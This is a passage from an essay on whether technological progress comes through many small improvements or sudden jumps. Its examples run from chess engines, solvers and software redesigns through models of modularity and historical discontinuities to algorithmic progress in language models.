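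Detecting a gain of 2 points takes a huge number of games. Volunteers lend their computers to a system called Fishtest, which plays the patched engine against the current one. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires contributors to test each idea separately. The patched engine first plays short games, in which each side gets 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, it plays games six times as long.

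Fishtest keeps playing games until the results favor one of two hypotheses strongly enough, a method that Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains. For the short games, the hypotheses are that the patch adds nothing and that it adds 2 points. For the longer games, they are that it adds 0.5 points and that it adds 2.5. (According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the points are on an Elo scale adjusted so that the proportion of draws doesn't affect how long a test takes.) Fishtest accepts the patch once the results are about 19 times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one, and rejects it if the reverse happens. This keeps the chance of either kind of mistake near 5%.

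Chess engine patches that pass testing are usually tiny improvements. One from August 2025, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250817-2046* (2025), won 15,908 of its 60,796 games and lost 15,609, a gain of about 1.7 rating points, and gained about 3.8 points in a second test. Another, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026), gained about 1.4 points over 78,172 very long games and 2.4 points over 44,360 more, but seemed to make the engine about 1.5 points weaker in short games.

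Even these figures are probably too high. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* explains that the estimates for successful patches are biased upward, so the engine's measured progress is usually less than their sum. Patches that get lucky in testing are more likely to pass, which resembles the Beavis effect in genetics. The January 2020 release notes for Stockfish 11 report a gain of 50 points over version 10 from hundreds of changes. If there were 200 changes, the average one added a quarter of a point, although some were probably meant to fix or simplify the code rather than strengthen play.

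### The switch to a neural network

Until August 2020, the chess program Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand from concepts such as king safety. That month the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Programmers had first used this kind of network for shogi, or Japanese chess. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so an ordinary processor can update the score quickly.

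Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 games, as much as hundreds of average changes combined. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports a gain of more than 100 points after less than a month, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. In AI Impacts' terms, that is a discontinuity of roughly two years, smaller than the one in computer chess in 2007.

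The jump doesn't appear in every record. The chess site rebel13.nl compares yearly progress on two rating lists, which calculate Elo differently. On one list, ratings rose by 125 points in 2020, after average gains of 31 points a year over the previous three years. On the other, they rose by 38 points, down from an average of 47.

In Henderson and Clark's terms, the switch was mainly a modular innovation, because the evaluation worked in a new way but the search still needed only a score for each position. This connection was simple enough that the developers could offer both evaluations and let users choose. They still had to adjust the rest of the engine, and Stockfish's notes for version 12 credit the gain in strength to both the network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole." *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* estimates the full gain over version 11 at about 130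 Elo points.

Stockfish kept improving after the switch. According to its release notes, version 14 was at least 400 rating points ahead of version 7, a top engine in 2016. The initial switch therefore accounts for at most about 23% of those points, though the test conditions differed. The rest didn't all come from small patches, since version 14 also had a larger network and billions of new training positions.

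The developers removed the handwritten evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The gap had grown by roughly 160 points since the switch, partly because the developers had concentrated on the network. As with fluid cracking in oil refining, later improvements to the new method added more than its introduction had.

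### AlphaZero and the strongest engines today

DeepMind had already shown that a very different design could beat Stockfish. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, replaced both the evaluation and the search. Its neural network learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The network guided the search toward the most promising moves, so AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

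Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer chess championship, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* adds that AlphaZero stayed ahead even when Stockfish had ten times as much thinking time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only with 30 times as much.

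The match was closer than the number of wins suggests. With 839 draws, AlphaZero scored 57.5%, a lead of about 52 Elo points. About two years later, Stockfish 11 was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten, and it still had no neural network. We can't compare the two numbers directly, because AlphaZero ran on specialised chips, the many draws in long games compress Elo differences, and Stockfish's gain partly reflects how well it beats older versions of itself. Still, the numbers suggest that a few years of patches can add as much strength as a new design did.

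Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in 2019, and in 2020 it beat Stockfish 106–94 in the final of another tournament. But Stockfish has won every TCEC season since mid-2020, including one that finished just before it switched to NNUE. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports the latest win, 59–41 against a relative newcomer in early 2026.

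The best engines are now close in strength. *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)* (2025) lists Torch, Stockfish and Reckless within 13 points of each other in a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish is still improving. Version 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which was up to 46 points stronger than version 17. Both releases changed the network's architecture. Stockfish also benefits from AlphaZero's approach, because its developers now train the network on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated.

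### Solvers for planning problems

Companies use software called solvers to plan things like flight schedules and deliveries. A linear program is a problem of minimising or maximising a total, such as cost, within limits that are also simple sums. In a mixed-integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes on a route. This usually makes the problem much harder.

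*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the beginning and end of that period. Computers had become about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms made solvers about 9 times faster again on linear programs and 50 times on mixed-integer programs, for total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times. On a log scale, algorithms account for 42% of the gain on linear programs and 57% on mixed-integer programs. These are averages, and the speed-ups varied greatly between problems. The averages also understate the algorithms' contribution, because new solvers can finish in seconds many problems that the old ones couldn't solve, and no meaningful speed-up can be calculated for those.

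Progress looks even faster over a period that includes the 1990s. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test of commercial solvers on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, all on the same hardware. Their speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a total gain of nearly 700,000-fold. The trend was steady partly because it averages many problems of varying difficulty.

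One release nevertheless made its solver almost ten times as fast, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). It added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had devised an important kind in 1958, but specialists long thought it was useless in practice. A chart of the solvers' progress labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog." On a log scale, a tenfold jump makes up about 17% of the total gain of nearly 700,000-fold. That is large for one release, but most of the gain came from elsewhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also concludes that no single technique explains the solvers' progress.

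### Old solvers on new computers

SAT solvers take a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false and look for values that make the whole formula true. Engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved by three old solvers and three new ones.

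| Solvers | On a 1999 computer | On a 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| From 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| From 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, but the two combinations tied at 124 when Fichte and colleagues counted every problem that at least one of the three solvers could handle. The new computer alone added 27 problems and new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. Much of the gain therefore required both, as with electric motors and the new factory layout. The problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, which may favour the newer solvers.

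All six solvers shared one basic design, so the table doesn't measure the effect of the redesign that SAT researchers call the "CDCL Revolution." Before the late 1990s, the leading solvers guessed values for variables, followed the consequences and backed up when they reached a contradiction. CDCL solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and record a new rule that keeps them from repeating the mistake elsewhere.

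The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers of both kinds in the same plain style, which makes them easier to compare. On the 2019 computer, his older design solved 4 of the 200 problems and his CDCL solver solved 98. Adding a separate program that simplifies each problem before the solver runs raised the older design's count to 45, but the CDCL solver's only to 104. With that program included, the redesign slightly more than doubled the number of problems solved, and the modern solvers nearly doubled it again to 191. The redesign combined several innovations, including faster ways to track the rules and better ways to choose the next guess.

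### Algorithms that leap and algorithms that stall

A solver combines many algorithms, or step-by-step methods of calculation. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, each for one task, such as sorting a list. Around half had improved little or not at all. About 14% had improved enormously, mostly because a new method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem. For problems with a million to a billion items, 30% to 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as computer hardware.

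Algorithms can improve in leaps like this because a better method may change how the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose the old method needs *n*² steps for *n* items and the new one needs *n* log₂ *n*. The new method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. No fixed percentage improvement to the old method could match that speedup as the problems got larger.

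Sherry and Thompson counted changes in how fast an algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem, so they wouldn't have detected a patch that made an algorithm 20% faster. Some of the algorithm families that showed no improvement by this measure had already reached the best possible growth rate.

A better growth rate also doesn't guarantee a faster program. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-discovered algorithm that solves linear programs in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps grows at most polynomially with the number of variables and constraints, however many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). There is no sign yet that the algorithm has changed practical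 solvers, but it was released less than two weeks ago.

Earlier breakthroughs in linear programming had mixed results. The ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first with a polynomial limit on its running time, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* notes that no version of it has worked well in practice. Interior-point methods followed in 1984 and became a standard part of solvers. The simplex method, from 1947, can be extremely slow in the worst case but is fast on most real problems. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* still lists it among the main categories in which developers compete.

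### Why large programs become harder to change

Large programs such as operating systems and web browsers have no single score like Elo. Their users want new features, support for new devices and fewer faults, and a program's structure affects how much work each takes.

Meir Lehman and László Belady began studying how software changes at IBM around 1970, using the history of the operating system OS/360. Lehman eventually proposed eight laws of software evolution for programs that people use in the real world. The first is that such a program must keep changing or it will become steadily less satisfactory, because the world around it changes. The second is that its complexity increases as it changes, unless somebody works to reduce it. In OS/360, the number of modules (separate parts of the program) grew steadily with each release, but the number that programmers had to alter for each release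 grew much faster.

Lehman's laws are more like rules of thumb than laws of physics. Lehman predicted that a software system's growth would slow as it became more complex, but in 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that the growth of the Linux operating system was accelerating. Much of Linux's code consisted of drivers, which connect it to particular devices and depend little on each other.

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to debt, and programmers now call this technical or design debt. A shortcut saves time today, but every later change takes a little longer until somebody cleans up the code. Suppose a patch takes 10 hours, and each patch makes the next one take 1% longer. After 100 patches, the next one takes 27 hours. If a redesign takes 500 hours and brings the time back down to 10, it saves more time than it took once the program has had 26 more patches,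 so it isn't worth doing for a program that needs only 10 more.

Regular small repairs can keep technical debt from building up. Stockfish's developers expect a patch that adds a lot of complexity to show a large benefit, while a patch that simplifies the code only has to show that it probably doesn't make the engine weaker.

### How Mozilla's redesign changed the cost of patches

The best-known study of a redesign, *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) by Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin, examines the web browser Mozilla. Mozilla began in 1998, when Netscape published its browser's source code. Volunteers found the code hard to work on because its parts were closely connected. Later that year, a team redesigned it to be more modular, meaning that its parts depended less on each other.

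MacCormack and colleagues mapped which files in the program depended on which others. If file A uses file B, and B uses file C, a change to C could cause problems in both A and B. They calculated the propagation cost, the average share of all files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through such chains. It was about 17% for the first version of Mozilla and 5% for a version of Linux of similar size. After the redesign, Mozilla's fell to under 3%. In a program of about 1,700 files, that is a drop from roughly 290 files to fewer than 50.

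After the redesign, a programmer fixing one file had far fewer others to worry about, and people could work on different parts without constantly coordinating. That helps most when a program still needs many changes and most of them fit inside one module. A change that cuts across the new boundaries can still take a lot of work. The study measured the code's structure, not the hours programmers spent on it, and a file that a change could affect often needs no attention.

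Redesigns can also go badly. At around the same time, Netscape decided to replace the code that draws web pages, and didn't release its next major browser until November 2000. In the meantime, Microsoft's Internet Explorer took over most of the market. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued that year that Netscape should never have started from scratch, because untidy old code often contains years of fixes for bugs that programmers writing a new version will have to find again. Netscape had other problems, though, such as Microsoft supplying its browser free with Windows. The new code later became the basis of Firefox, which won back many users after 2004.

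### Which programs fit which pattern

Patches account for most of the measured progress in chess engines and planning solvers. Developers of both can test small changes reliably, and performance depends on how well the program handles thousands of different positions or problems. But the largest single steps each contributed roughly a sixth to a quarter of the gain on a log scale. SAT solvers depended more on redesign, because the switch to CDCL contributed about as much as two decades of refinement.

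Individual algorithms are the clearest case of software improving through a few large innovations, especially on large problems. In browsers and operating systems, a redesign may do little for users at first, and its value depends on how many patches follow.

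## Why do improvements usually add up smoothly, and when does performance jump?

Whether small changes add up depends largely on how much a system's parts affect each other. Small gains accumulate when people can improve one part without disturbing the rest. But if every change disrupts many other parts, most changes make the system worse, and progress may stall until someone changes several parts at once.

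### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, illustrated the first case with a story in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current unit.

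Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phone rings each time either man adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in only about 43 of every million attempts, while Hora finishes a unit in about 90% of attempts. Simon calculated that Hora would be about 4,000 times as fast. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, corrects Simon's arithmetic and gets 1,973 times, because Tempus needs an average of 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174. Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance is 0.1%, the same formula makes him only about 1.5 times as fast.

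The story is about assembly rather than improvement, but Simon applied the same idea to searching for a solution. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and needs only about 500. If it clicked only when both dials in a pair were right, the burglar would need about 25,000. Small improvements work well when people can detect and keep each gain before the rest is finished, as the burglar can with each click.

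Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. He compared it to a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in hours, but the rooms take days to match each other. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and is affected only by the overall temperature of the other rooms in the long run.

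An engineer can improve a subsystem of this kind without understanding the details of all the others. Mozilla's redesign moved the browser closer to this condition by reducing how many files a change could affect. But the remaining connections can still cause trouble. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers called Simon's hope that these connections matter little "a little optimistic", because their effects are nonlinear and hard to predict. Saltzer adds that designers may struggle to find the right way to divide a system, because thousands of wrong ways also look plausible.

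### Kauffman's NK model

The NK model, from the late 1980s, shows what happens as the connections between parts increase. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) credits it to the biologist Stuart Kauffman and to Levin and Weinberger. A system has *N* parts, each with two possible versions. How much a part contributes to performance depends on its own version and on the versions of *K* other parts. The contribution for each combination of versions is random, and a design's score is the average contribution of its parts.

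If *K* is 0, no part depends on any other, so one version of each part is always better. Repeatedly making single changes that raise the score will then always lead to the best design. If *K* is *N* − 1, every part depends on every other, so any single change replaces all the contributions with new random numbers. Many designs are then local peaks, where no single change is an improvement even though better designs exist.

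The number of local peaks in the fully connected case is easy to work out. Each design has *N* neighbours that differ from it by one change, and it is a peak if it scores higher than all of them. Since the scores are unrelated, the chance of that is 1/(*N* + 1). There are 2^*N* possible designs, so, as *Local Optima Networks* (2014) gives it,

expected number of local peaks = 2^*N* / (*N* + 1).

With ten parts that is 1,024/11, or about 93 peaks. With twenty parts it is about 50,000.

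Interactions between parts make better designs possible, but small changes usually stop at a local peak below the best design. If the contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, a typical design scores 0.5. Without interactions, single changes reach a score of about 0.67. With ten fully connected parts, the average local peak scores about 0.64, while the best of the 1,024 designs scores about 0.79. The problem gets worse in larger systems. *Models of Extinction* notes that peaks in the fully connected model get lower as the number of parts grows, and with 100 parts the average peak scores about 0.57.

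Leaving a local peak without first accepting a worse design requires changing at least two parts at once. By trial and error, finding a combination that works is much harder than finding a single change, because a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

Testing changes one at a time can miss an improvement even when only two parts are involved. Suppose a machine makes 100 units a day. A new motor alone cuts output to 90, and a new gearbox alone cuts it to 95, but together they raise it to 120. Anyone who tests the changes separately will reject both. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system can't have more than one peak unless it contains at least one pair like this, where each change reverses the effect of the other. But the number of such pairs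 doesn't determine the number of peaks.

Real systems lie somewhere between the two extremes. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt et al., 2017) points out that the fully random version has more peaks than biologists find when they measure fitness in real organisms. It also shows that the arrangement of the connections matters, not just their number, which Kauffman and Weinberger had doubted.

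Dividing a system into modules helps mainly because people can escape from a trap by rearranging a single module. Splitting the ten fully connected parts into two separate blocks of five also reduces the average number of peaks from 93 to 28, and an engineer can test all 32 versions of each block separately, which takes 64 tests instead of 1,024. But the split system also has fewer interactions. When Ghafari and colleagues kept the average amount of interaction constant, grouping it into blocks slightly increased the number of peaks, while confining it to a small minority of the parts eliminated most of them. A modular system can therefore have just as many traps as any other.

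### Experience curves

Manufacturing costs often fall along a regular path called an experience curve. Research on these curves goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft production by T. P. Wright. If *y* is the total number of units produced so far, the cost of the next one is roughly proportional to *y*^−α, where α measures how fast costs fall. A typical value of α is 0.32, so costs fall by 20% each time total production doubles, and the 200th aircraft costs 80% as much as the 100th. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in production, the cost is 11% of its starting level.

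McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derived this curve from a simple model of trial and error. A technology has many parts, each with its own cost, and changing one part also changes the costs of some others. Each attempt at innovation goes as follows:

1. Choose a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect, including the part itself.
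3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

If changing a part doesn't affect any other part, and its cost lies between 0 and 1, half of all random attempts lower the cost when it is 0.5, but only one in ten does when it is 0.1. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, so the proportional gains stay about the same size but take longer to find each time, which produces the shape of an experience curve.

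Connections slow the process because several parts have to improve together. If a change affects three parts that each cost 0.1, an attempt succeeds only when the three new costs add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 220 tries. When every change affects *d* parts, McNerney and colleagues find that in the long run

α = 1 / (γ*d*),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. The total number of parts in the technology doesn't affect α. The table shows the results when γ is 1.

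| Parts affected by each change | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Increase in attempts needed to cut costs tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 100,000-fold |
| 10 | 7% | 10-billion-fold |

The figure for three parts is close to the typical 20%.

The same model can produce sudden progress. In most real designs some parts have more connections than others, and the parts that are hardest to improve eventually account for most of the cost. If several parts are about equally hard to improve, the random variation in their progress averages out and the total cost falls steadily. If there is only one such part, the total barely moves for long periods and then drops sharply when someone improves that part. Halving the cost of a part that makes up 90% of the total cuts the total by 45%, whereas halving the cost of one part among a hundred equal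 ones cuts it by half a percent. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part design in which the worst part could improve only through changes that affected at least four parts, compared with two for the next worst, and its cost fell in irregular steps.

The connections between parts never change in this model, so it describes improvement within a fixed architecture. McNerney and colleagues expect costs to fall faster after a redesign that reduces the connections, which fits the idea that a redesign can matter mainly through the small improvements that follow it. They suggest testing the model by comparing maps of real designs with cost records, but they didn't do this. The innovators in the model also try things at random, while real engineers use what they know. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that such models leave out the exchange between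 science and technology.

The curves don't prove that production causes the improvement. If production grows by a fixed percentage every year, a cost that falls with cumulative production looks almost the same as one that falls with time. Some researchers think time or the rate of production predicts costs better than cumulative production does.

### Four causes of jumps

Performance can jump when steady progress crosses a threshold, as it did in 1919 when planes gained enough range to cross the Atlantic. The first intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold in 1957. According to Grace, it cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when its engines stop. Any such missile that could cross the Atlantic had to travel at around 7,000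 knots, far faster than a plane. Someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

Jumps can also happen when the parts of a system are worthless until all of them are in place, like the dials of Simon's safe without the clicks. A telegraph cable that covers 99% of the distance across an ocean can't carry a message. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by ship, which took more than a week. A cable laid that year worked for about a month. In 1865 a ship laid more than 1,000 miles of a new cable before the cable snapped, and lasting service began in 1866. Citrate use in *E. coli* is a milder case, because the enabling mutation had a small benefit before the refining mutations arrived. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an argument that general intelligence may be another such system, "a machine that becomes far more powerful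 once the last gear is added."

A new physical principle can raise the limit on what is possible. Superconductors conduct electricity with no resistance, but only when they are cold enough. Between 1911 and 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose gradually from about 4 kelvin to about 30, and physicists thought that theory ruled out going much higher. In 1986 researchers discovered a new kind of superconductor, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, which worked at around 30 kelvin, only modestly above the trend. A related material passed 90 kelvin the following year, and others reached about 125 by 1988. New physics doesn't always cause a jump. Grace looked at eight trends related to basic physics and found that they weren't especially jumpy.

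Finally, a measure can jump because few people had been trying to improve it. Where many people compete to improve something valuable, they have usually made the easy gains already. In 1918 Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, while the previous record that Grace could find was about 1 mile. Engineers may have had the ability to build such a gun for some time but no reason to. Its shells were small and too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany used it mainly to frighten Parisians. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

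### The first nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons met several of these conditions at once. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to roughly twice as powerful. In 1945 the bomb Fat Man was about 4,500 times as powerful by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

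The work behind the bomb was much more gradual. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and over the next seven years they and thousands of engineers measured how uranium behaves, built reactors, separated uranium isotopes, produced plutonium and learned to compress it with ordinary explosives. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, about 90% of which went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. None of this raised the record for explosive power until the first test in July 1945, because an explosive chain reaction needs both a critical mass of material and a way to bring it together quickly enough.

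Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that the need for a critical mass explains very little of the leap's size. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium was important until after 1938, so the threshold could have held progress back by seven years at most. Even if nuclear explosives had improved steadily over those years, each year would have brought roughly as much progress as a thousand years had before. The main cause was the switch from chemical to nuclear energy. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical reactions from the same weight of material, and no usable energy source falls between the two.

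The first nuclear weapons were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, but they may not have been cheaper for their power. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Dividing the development costs among the first nine bombs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the cost of turning the explosive into a weapon.

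### How often technologies have jumped

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps from friends, online questions and a public offer of rewards, then looked for data on related measures. At each new data point, they compared the progress since the previous point with the earlier trend, which they usually treated as linear or exponential. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, which counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

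The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was worth more than 100 years of progress. They also judged whether each one was robust, meaning it clearly broke with an established trend, because noisy or sparse data could make an ordinary point look like a jump.

Grace reports that they examined 37 trends (38 by another count in the same post) and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities:

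- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the Great Eastern
- the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858
- the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866
- the Paris Gun
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge, in 1931
- the first nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- the superconductor that passed 90 kelvin

Five more events caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for this to mean much.

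About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, these discontinuities supplied 16% of a trend's total progress on a logarithmic scale. The researchers had deliberately looked for technologies and measures that seemed likely to have jumped, so Grace treats the 32% as an upper limit on how common such jumps are in technology generally. Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin, for example, caused no discontinuity in American syphilis cases or deaths, partly because treatment was already improving quickly.

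Trends in the features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities of any kind, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Measures of a product's main purpose had fewer discontinuities than measures of its less important features. Four of the ten large events were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. These comparisons involve few trends, and people may be better at noticing jumps in products.

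Discontinuities also tended to occur when the rate of progress changed. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the tallest human structures grew from 5 metres to 13 over about seven thousand years. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the tallest pyramid stood at 146.5. The fast growth stopped there, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A jump can therefore be a sign that more fast progress is coming, even if it doesn't last, although Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

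### How the choice of measure can create or hide a jump

The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. The telegraph therefore produced a large discontinuity in the speed of short messages but not in the speed of long reports. Grace also found that the total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic grew quite smoothly.

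The assumed shape of the earlier trend can matter just as much. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used because they had no complete record for all ships, had been growing faster and faster, along a curve closer to a hyperbola. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Changing the assumed trend had the opposite effect for land speed records. They have no discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against one straight line, but AI Impacts found four, of 12 to 25 years, after dividing the same records into several straight lines.

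Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them look larger in fields that had been improving slowly. If a measure has been growing by 0.7% a year, an invention that doubles it adds about a century of progress at the earlier rate. In a field where performance doubles every two years, the same doubling adds only two years of progress and wouldn't count as a discontinuity.

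## How much of the progress in language models came from the transformer?

Language models have improved so quickly that even a very large innovation may not stand out as a jump. The best-known estimate is that better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality about every eight months. At that rate, an innovation that cuts the compute sevenfold equals less than two years of ordinary progress. To measure the transformer's contribution, researchers therefore have to separate it from the effects of many smaller changes and of enormous growth in training compute.

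Researchers usually compare methods by compute-equivalent gain. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in real text. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10x. In principle, gains from separate innovations should multiply.

### The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow, and new methods make both more effective by a fixed percentage each year. They counted any improvement that growth in size and data couldn't explain as progress in methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity,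 as the growth left over after accounting for inputs.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Extended over 2014–2023, that rate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000x. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so on a log scale, methods account for 42% of the combined growth and compute for 58%.

The equation behind the 22,000x estimate assumed steady progress and couldn't measure most innovations separately, so the estimate can't show that new ideas arrived steadily, though many people read it that way. Ho and colleagues added a term for the transformer and estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2x, with a 95% interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. On a log scale, that is about 20% of the gain from methods, which would leave four-fifths to everything else.

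Ho and colleagues called the 22,000x figure a naive extrapolation, and no model in their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000x. The conference version of their paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. At 22 months, the gain over nine years would be only about 30x.

The equation also assumes that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption could distort the result. If developers with better methods also use more data, the equation attributes some of the methods' gains to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If better methods let developers use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% in the first case and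 93% in the second.

Ho and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because in controlled experiments loss falls much faster with extra data than their equation implies. Whitfill's rough correction for this makes the rate of progress about nine times lower. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their sample. The full correction would reduce 22,000x to about 3x. It is probably too large, since later experiments found more than 3x even in tiny models.

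*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) does allow for differences between developers. It found that methods shared across the industry improved compute efficiency by only 7.5x over its sample period, while efficiency differed between developers by up to 61x. Compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. The study used a limited set of benchmarks and left out reasoning models, but its results don't fit well with a steady flow of improvements that reached every developer.

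### Taking a modern transformer apart

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researchers choose how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The model had only 3.6 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

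| Newer component | What the component does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | Keeps the network's internal values in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how training adjusts the parameters | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17x |
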